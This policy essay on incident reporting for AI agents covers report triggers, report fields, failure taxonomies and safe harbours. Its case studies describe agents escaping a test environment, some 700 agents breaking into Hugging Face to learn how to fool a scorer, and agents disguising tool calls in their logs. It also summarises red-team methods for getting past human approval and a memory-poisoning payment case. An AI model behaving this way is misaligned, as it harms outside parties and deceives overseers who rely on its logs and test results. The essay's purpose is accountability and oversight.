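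Matias and Zhang therefore argue that reporting should extend along the whole supply chain, from the model's developer to the organisations that use agents. They cite an experiment at the University of Toronto in June, in which researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. They consider this more concerning than the Hugging Face break-in. Such an attack might not involve a frontier developer, so the state laws might not require anyone to report it.

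The travel company, which holds the trace, also knows more than the laboratory about much of what goes wrong. If the agent booked and cancelled hundreds of rooms, the laboratory might have no way to notice.

The main argument against requiring deployers to report failures is the burden on small companies. The California Legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation might then be necessary. A travel company with ten employees would struggle to decide within 72 hours whether an odd booking was a critical safety incident. If every deployer had to report, the authorities would also receive several reports of the same fault in a popular model.

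The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems suggests a compromise. Deployers could tell the developer about serious failures, and the developer could decide whether they formed a pattern and report to the authorities. Deployers of open models could report to the authorities directly, since there may be no developer monitoring the system. This would require a clear division of responsibility, which does not yet exist. NIST's November bulletin listed clarifying the roles of developers, deployers and users as future work.

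### How wide the trigger should be

GovAI recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw agents reaching the internet without permission, more than six weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. If a rule had required OpenAI to report near misses, a regulator could have asked questions in time to stop the evaluation.

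*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) offers one model for such a trigger. Developers would write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier system, setting out claims about why it is safe. An incident would be any event that weakens one of those claims, and the developer would have to tell the government within 24 hours of discovering it. If OpenAI had claimed that agents could not leave its test environment, it would have had to report the events of 26 May by the next day. The proposal ties the case to public release, so it would need to be extended to cover internal tests.

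The trigger adapts to each system, which is an advantage over a fixed list of harms. It also gives developers a reason to make vague claims, which an event cannot easily weaken. A regulator would have to reject vague cases for the trigger to work.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, says that a company that defines cybersecurity incidents too narrowly will miss attacks, and one that defines them too widely will waste its security team's time. A complicated definition also gives attackers more time, because staff take longer to decide whether an event counts. The definition of California's fourth event is complicated in this way. Before reporting, a developer has to decide whether its model deceived it, whether a test was designed to provoke the deception, and whether the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

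Over-reporting is a danger with agents because they produce so many records. When Anthropic searched for break-ins, its filter flagged 9.2 million transcripts. If the law had required a report for each one, the few that mattered would have been nearly impossible to find.

Few people would propose a trigger that wide, but even a moderate one could lead to unnecessary reports. Each time the Lisbon agent tries to spend €901 and the payment tool blocks it, the attempt could count as a near miss. A blocked payment is better treated as a control that worked, unless the agent then looked for a way around the block.

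A narrow trigger does not guarantee useful reports either. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend infrastructure that makes reporting easier. They also note that no standards exist for AI incidents, so two developers could report the same failure in ways that are not comparable.

I think reporting should have two speeds. Developers would have 72 hours to report that an agent had entered an outsider's system without permission, disabled its monitoring, or made an unauthorised payment above a set amount, even if nobody was hurt. Staff could recognise these events much faster than they could recognise a materially increased catastrophic risk. Near misses and minor cases such as the visa applications could go into a periodic summary. Large frontier developers already send California summaries of any assessments they make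 of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state could add near misses to these summaries without creating a new office or form.

California has no scheduled review that would consider that change. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but the review covers only who counts as a frontier developer and which models count as frontier models, not what counts as a critical safety incident. New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the state's law, but its first report is not due until 2028.

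## What a failure report contains and how it is used

California's law requires developers to report little more than the date of a critical safety incident, the reasons it qualifies as one and a short description. That is enough to record the incident, but preventing a repeat requires knowing how the agent came to cause it.

### Why one input and one output are not enough

When a chatbot gives bad advice, you can usually see the whole failure in the question and answer. Suppose instead that in April the traveller types, "Book Casa do Rio for three nights", and the Lisbon agent replies, "Booked and paid, €312." Neither message looks wrong, but when the traveller arrives on 11 May, the guesthouse has no booking and has received no money, because the agent paid another company.

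The cause lies partly before the two messages and partly between them. On 2 March, while planning an earlier trip, the agent read a web page that listed a firm called CR Reservas as the guesthouse's payment handler, and saved this to its memory. On 14 April it took the payee from memory without checking with the guesthouse. On the approval screen, the agent wrote "Pay Casa do Rio €312", and the traveller agreed.

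Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a report to describe an agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory accesses that led to the failure. No single component malfunctioned in this case. The memory returned what the agent had stored, and the payment tool paid the specified firm.

When a failure involves many agents, a complete record of one may not be enough. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had taken on work from a single coordinating agent, either directly or through other agents. An investigator with only one of those nine transcripts would see an agent following a request, but might not learn who had started the project.

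### The proposed fields

Two groups of researchers have listed what a report on an agent should contain. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, start from accident investigation in fields such as aviation and ask what information would reveal an incident's causes. Pustozerova and colleagues, writing in September 2026 with input from 23 experts, focus on attacks. Both lists include most of the following points.

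**Trace.** Both groups want the messages, the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the results. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the inputs and outputs of each part of the scaffold, since a filter or formatting code can also cause a failure. The model's written reasoning is useful but not conclusive, because it does not always match the process that produced the action.

**Memory.** Pustozerova and colleagues, unlike Ezell and colleagues, ask for reports to include every memory read and write. If the agent can change a data source, the report needs the source's contents, not just its version number. In the Casa do Rio case, the entry of 2 March is the most important evidence.

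**Tools and versions.** A report should list separately the tools an agent could have used and those it did use, with the exact inputs it gave them. Ezell and colleagues would also record a tool's state before and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. If the agent works through a browser, someone also has to work out what each recorded click meant.

**Autonomy.** An agent's autonomy during an incident can also differ from what its designers intended. A product may require approval for every payment, but if the user approved one on a misleading screen, the agent had more freedom in practice than it was designed to have. Pustozerova and colleagues call the designed level theoretical autonomy and the actual level effective autonomy, and acknowledge that nobody has settled how to document either.

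**Delegation.** The report should name the person or agent that started the task, everyone who passed it on, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. It should also list the other agents involved and the messages between them.

Pustozerova and colleagues also include the authentication tokens. A company should be careful with that field, because anyone who reads the report could use a token that is still valid to access the account. A hash would identify the token without that risk.

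Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of a failure into three kinds. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training or scaffold. Contextual factors come from the task and its surroundings, such as a false web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting, though the term does not assume that an agent thinks as a person does. A failure normally has causes of more than one kind, and each needs a different repair.

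A short report on the wrong payment might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | On 14 April the agent paid €312 to CR Reservas instead of the guesthouse Casa do Rio. The traveller discovered this on 11 May |
| Harm | Loss of €312; no room on arrival |
| Versions | Scaffold 4.2, payment tool 1.8, the laboratory's model of 2 April |
| Instruction | "Book Casa do Rio for three nights" |
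| Trace | 10:02 read payee from memory; 10:03 asked for approval; 10:04 received approval and paid |
| Memory | "Casa do Rio takes payment through CR Reservas", saved on 2 March from a web page. The company has no copy of the page |
| Tools | Available: browser, email, calendar, payment. Used on 14 April: payment |
| Autonomy | By design: traveller approves each payment. In effect: traveller approved a screen that did not name the payee |
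| Delegation | Traveller to Lisbon agent to hotel sub-agent, with a limit of €400 for one room |
| Likely causes | System: the agent wrote its own approval text. Contextual: the page was false or out of date. Cognitive: the agent treated a remembered payee as a verified one |
| Unknown | Whether someone wrote the page to mislead agents |
| Correction | The approval screen now takes the payee from the payment call. The company is searching other travellers' memories for CR Reservas |

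The report leaves out the traveller's name and the contents of the inbox. Ezell and colleagues likewise separate what a company reports from what it keeps for an investigator who asks.

The "unknown" row matters because a company forced to choose one cause on the first day would have to guess. If a fraudster planted the page, this was an attack, and other travel companies need a warning about CR Reservas. If the page was just old, the fault lies in the travel company's own design.

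Neither list is a finished form. Pustozerova and colleagues call theirs preliminary and leave open which fields should be mandatory. A small deployer could probably fill in the twelve rows above, but not keep a full record of every context, message and memory change.

### From single events to kinds of failure

A regulator with a thousand such reports needs to know how many describe the same problem. A failure-mode taxonomy defines kinds of failure so that two people who read the same trace can give it the same label, and the regulator can then count the labels. Microsoft's taxonomy and MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, show how much a taxonomy depends on the source of its categories.

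Microsoft has classified AI failures since 2019. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the company worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations in 2020 on a catalogue of attacks that became MITRE ATLAS. The first taxonomy for agents followed in April 2025, based on interviews with practitioners, exercises in which several companies imagined possible attacks, and some early experience.

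A year later Microsoft revised it after its red team, the staff who attack its products to find weaknesses, had spent twelve months on agents already in use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven kinds:

| Added kind | What it could look like on the Lisbon trip |
|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | A tool from a public registry comes with harmful instructions in its description |
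| Goal hijacking | Text that seems to help with the booking steers the agent towards another purpose |
| Trust escalation between agents | A hotel's agent claims to speak for the travel company, and nobody checks |
| Visual attack | A web page contains text too small for a person to read but not for the agent |
| Session contamination | A false detail early in the conversation biases later choices |
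| Abuse of MCP or plugins | One malicious server changes how the agent uses a trustworthy one |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent tells a stranger which actions need approval |

Microsoft's testers found that getting around human approval was the failure they could exploit most consistently. They wore reviewers down with requests or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Some attacks needed no human action after the user had started the agent. One remedy Microsoft proposes is for software to write the approval text from the tool call, not from the agent's description. This would have helped in the Casa do Rio case.

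Cemri and colleagues built MAST by collecting traces of several agents working together on tasks such as programming and mathematics, and looking for the reasons that runs failed. They identified 14 failure modes in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the work. Reid and colleagues noted that about a third of the failures came from miscoordination.

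They also tested whether people could apply the labels consistently. Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa corrects for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of labels on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If raters agree on 90% of labels and chance alone would produce 20%, kappa is $(0.9 - 0.2)/(1 - 0.2)$, or 0.875. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, so 0.88 is high. But fifteen traces is a small sample for 14 kinds, and some kinds probably appeared no more than once or twice.

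| | Microsoft, version 2.0 | MAST |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How can someone make an agent do harm? | Why do groups of agents fail at their tasks? |
| Data | Attacks by Microsoft's own testers, added to interviews and forecasts | Traces of multi-agent systems at work |
| Agreement between raters | No figure in Microsoft's announcement | Kappa of 0.88 on 15 traces |
| Main result | Testers could get around human approval most consistently | Failures come from design and coordination as well as from weak checking |
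| What it tends to miss | How often failures occur without an attacker | Harm during a task that succeeds |

MAST defines a failure as a run that misses its objective, so an agent that booked the right room but told the organiser about the traveller's medical appointment would count as a success. Microsoft's findings have the opposite bias, because its testers looked for weaknesses and recorded the ones they could exploit. Neither source shows how often a traveller should expect problems.

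Later researchers have found that events do not always fit one label. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three cases in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. Two fitted easily, but in the third the agents drifted towards a middle figure, which matched no single entry. For this reason, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lets one failure have several labels. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same communication faults occur in runs that end in a correct one.

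Failure reports should probably allow several labels per event. The wrong payment involved a bad memory entry, a misleading approval screen and a missing check. An authority that kept only the first label would undercount problems with approval screens. An authority that keeps all the labels should publish the number of events as well as the number of labels, or one event with three labels will look like three events.

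### Evidence that disappears, exposes people or misleads

The travel company can fill in a report only if the evidence still exists. Ezell and colleagues found in 2025 that Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

If the travel company also deleted its logs after 30 days, it would have erased the record of the web page on 1 April, two weeks before the payment, and the record of the payment three days after the traveller arrived in Lisbon on 11 May. The AI Act's six-month minimum for high-risk systems would have preserved both records. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that even six months may be too short when an attacker gradually plants false information in an agent's memory.

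Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep records for a default period and extend it when they learn of a problem. They suggest a longer period for agents that can, for example, make purchases through a user's account. This would suit the Lisbon agent, whose company could keep records of payments and memory changes for a year or more and delete those of routine fare searches sooner.

Longer storage also leaves more private information on the company's servers. A full trace could include the colleague's message about chemotherapy, along with everything else the agent read in the inbox. Pustozerova and colleagues propose that standard reports use categories instead of free text, with each category broad enough to contain many reports. The category "Paid wrong recipient" protects the traveller's privacy better than a paragraph about a guesthouse in Lisbon. But it also omits the similar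 names and the old web page, so investigators would need a second, confidential version of the report.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit the duty to report by attacking a company so that the resulting report reveals its secrets. Agents can also make the evidence unreliable. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts it studied contained tool calls that agents had deliberately disguised, so that the log showed a different command from the one that ran. These disguises were small experiments and easy to spot, but they are still a good reason to store logs where the agent cannot write to them.

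Even a complete and accurate log may not show whose agent acted, as Hugging Face found. Signed requests and actor fields identify well-behaved agents, but they are little help against an intruder with a stolen password, which will not sign its requests. The developer can often link the activity to its agent from its own records if it knows which activity to look for. An early notice from the victim with times and network addresses may therefore help more to identify the agent than a universal register of agents.

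### What METR could and could not see

METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in provides the most detailed account so far of how outsiders investigate an agent failure. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in July and August. METR took no payment, though OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000.

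The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted in its drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited the team back twice and provided more. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. The team also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

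To check how much was missing, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this it concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. This method is useful to any investigator who has to rely on the company for data, because it tests one source against another.

With the wider access, METR could explain more about the attack. About 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had received impossible test tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had earlier said the agents were after solutions. A company that acted only on that account might have protected its answer files but left the impossible tasks in place.

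Other limits remained:

- OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, mostly in the week from 7 July. The warnings of May, OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident were out of scope.
- METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It allowed thirty direct quotations of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than a hundred.
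- The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors and often accepted the attackers' own view of events.

These reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did some of the agents that had used the message board. METR could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. A different company's model would have been a better choice, although OpenAI might not have wanted to send that company the transcripts.

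METR says that it depends on good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It writes that this affected judgement calls about drafting and redaction but that it stands by its conclusions. On the discussion site LessWrong, a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the terms and asked for the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board gets, which investigates American transport accidents and can compel companies to produce evidence.

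METR wants investigators to have more access than it had. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, a thorough inquiry would let outsiders run every model involved, recreate the situation, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They could then investigate why the agents were willing to do this, which METR's seven questions did not cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has proposed an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents. Such an agency could investigate without being invited, but it would have to compete with the laboratories for people who can interpret this kind of evidence.

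### Correcting the fault

An investigation helps the next traveller only if it leads to a change. The travel company's first correction, an approval screen that shows the real payee, would stop this failure whatever caused the bad memory entry, while deleting the entry would help only one traveller. The company should also replay the booking with a false payee in memory to confirm that the new screen reveals it.

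According to Hoefer's summary, the October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA call for a root cause analysis, a report after the event, and stronger containment before any restart. OpenAI's quick restart of its evaluations in July shows why it matters to strengthen containment first.

Outsiders usually have to take the company's word that a correction works. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The public information does not show how the agent came to follow the instructions in the email. Without the logs and a description of the change, nobody outside the company can judge whether a slightly different email would still succeed.

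### Aircraft and cars

American aviation and American car regulation collect reports in nearly opposite ways.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude, for instance, can tell NASA what happened. NASA's analysts remove the pilot's identity, look for hazards and add the account to a public database. NASA also returns a slip that proves the pilot filed a report. If the FAA later finds a violation, the slip can spare the pilot a fine or suspension, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

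Reporting near misses to NASA works partly because NASA can't punish pilots, and partly because the people involved know what went wrong and what prevented a crash. The EU has similar protections. Pustozerova and colleagues cite its aviation rules as evidence that the law can require reports without punishing the people who make them.

In 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report certain automated-vehicle crashes if the automated system had been in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies must report these crashes whether or not the software was to blame, so they can't wait to report until they have investigated the cause. The agency publishes much of the data.

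Reporting rules for agents could use the same trigger. A deployer might have to report any disputed payment above a set amount if an agent had access to the card at the time. The travel company would then report the €312 payment without first deciding whether a fraudster, the agent or the traveller had caused it.

The car rules also show that a mandatory report can be misleading. In October 2023 one of Cruise's driverless cars in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, whom another car had already struck, and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to the regulator left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty, and a further $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report. The car's video could show that a report was wrong. An agent's trace can be used in the same way, which is another reason not to let it expire.

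Raw crash counts make a company look worse if it drives more or detects more of its minor crashes. The agent disclosures of 2026 have the same weakness.

Neither system fits AI agents exactly. Removing a pilot's name from a report usually hides who wrote it, because thousands of pilots can describe the same kind of mistake. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, and a report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board would identify OpenAI even without its name. Confidentiality might work better for individual engineers, or for deployers such as travel companies, because there are many such companies.

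### GovAI's proposals and the safe harbour

GovAI published seven recommendations for the laws on incident reporting in September. Most of them address gaps that the 2026 cases exposed.

| Recommendation | The gap |
|---|---|
| Make developers report near misses | Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in triggered no report |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The known break-ins happened there, before any product reached a customer |
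| Require independent investigations of serious events | METR worked by invitation, within limits that OpenAI had agreed to |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face could not identify its intruder |
| Specify which data developers must keep | Logs can expire before anyone notices a failure |
| Try out safe harbours for candid, early reports | Companies fear that a report will become evidence against them |
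| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | EU rules do not make developers routinely tell each other what they learned |

The sixth, a safe harbour, is the most contentious. This rule would protect a company from some legal consequence if it reported the failure promptly and honestly.

Hoefer explains why companies might need protection from liability when they report failures. The most useful report describes what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards were weak. A plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers will therefore prefer a short, vague report, and they may advise engineers not to write down their suspicions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends protection against liability that arises from taking part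 in a reporting scheme. For voluntary schemes, it suggests that developers pay a deposit, which they get back gradually as they take part in good faith.

The case against the safe harbour is that someone may already have been harmed and would lose the right to sue. Hugging Face did not choose to take part in OpenAI's test, and a promise of better reports would be poor compensation for losing that right. A company could also treat the safe harbour as routine insurance, filing a report after each failure and changing nothing. The law aims to prevent failures as well as encourage candour about them, and the prospect of paying damages gives developers a reason to prevent them.

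The rule's effect depends largely on what it protects. If a law granted immunity for the event, OpenAI could have reported the break-in and owed Hugging Face nothing. If the law only kept the report out of court, Hugging Face could still sue and prove its case with its own logs, OpenAI's transcripts and witnesses. The narrower rule would reassure companies less, because an opponent could use a candid report to find evidence, but it would harm victims much less.

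The aviation system sensibly protects only people who quickly report inadvertent violations that did not end in an accident. Applied to agents, this rule would shield a developer that reported a flaw in its test environment before any agent got out, but not one whose agents had broken into another company or one that hid the flaw until a journalist asked. Protecting developers who report near misses does little harm, because there is no victim whose claim would be lost. Once an outsider has been harmed, the duty to report should be backed by penalties, as it was for Cruise.

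Pilots, however, are individuals who may lose their livelihood over an honest mistake, while a frontier developer is a large company that can afford lawyers and fines. The company may not need the same leniency, but the engineers who notice the problem might. A rule that protected them from dismissal for filing a report could bring in more information than one that protected their employer. GovAI's suggestion to test safe harbours is sound because nobody yet knows which version would change what companies write.

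### Common formats and shared alerts

Reports from different companies are hard to combine unless they use the same fields. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed this and related problems at a NIST workshop on 14 May, and NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Its list of future work includes evidence collection, information sharing and new resources to help model developers prepare.

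NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides from the workshop, divides the work into updating existing security practice for attacks on AI and developing recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. A traveller's loss of €312 would be a low priority in either part, unless the same web page had deceived thousands of agents.

Another presentation, Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), explains why a common form is difficult. AI failures depend heavily on where the system is used, and their causes may date from any stage of its life and are hard to infer from visible behaviour. An international standard in preparation, ISO/IEC 25870, would still define the data elements of a report. According to NIST's *ISO/IEC 25870*, the standard's drafters have compared forms for software flaws,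 medical devices and unsafe consumer products, along with the EU's and California's AI laws.

The OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing an AI incident, so that countries can compare their records. It builds on the OECD's distinction between an incident, which has led to harm, and a hazard, which plausibly could. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), use "incident" for both harm and near misses. Two countries using different definitions could therefore publish different totals for identical events, and anyone adding up the figures would first have to check which definition each country had used.

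A common form does not supply the missing evidence. The OECD's own incident monitor draws on news articles, as Ezell and colleagues point out, and journalists rarely have an agent's trace. The best arrangement for agents may be a short common form, with the trace attached for those entitled to see it.

Several organisations have proposed places to send the form. The Federation of American Scientists wants Congress to create a voluntary national hub, probably run by NIST. CSET proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and an easy channel for the public. The public channel matters for third parties because a guesthouse owner may be the first to notice that agents are paying the wrong firm, and has no other way to tell the developers. In October the White House gave Emil Michael, a senior defence official, the job of designing a process for laboratories to report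 incidents to the government.

Developers also warn each other directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to share information on exploitable flaws, unauthorised access to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear exactly how companies use the agreement. If an agent left its test environment because of a contractor's mistake, that might count as an exploitable flaw, but the agreement focused narrowly on national security and public safety, so a company could reasonably decide that it did not apply.

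The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is broader. Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it on 9 November and promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that the Call sets no deadlines. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign. If the Call had existed in July, Anthropic could have used it to warn the other signatories about Irregular's faulty tests, but the warning would not have gone to Google, whose model had also taken them.
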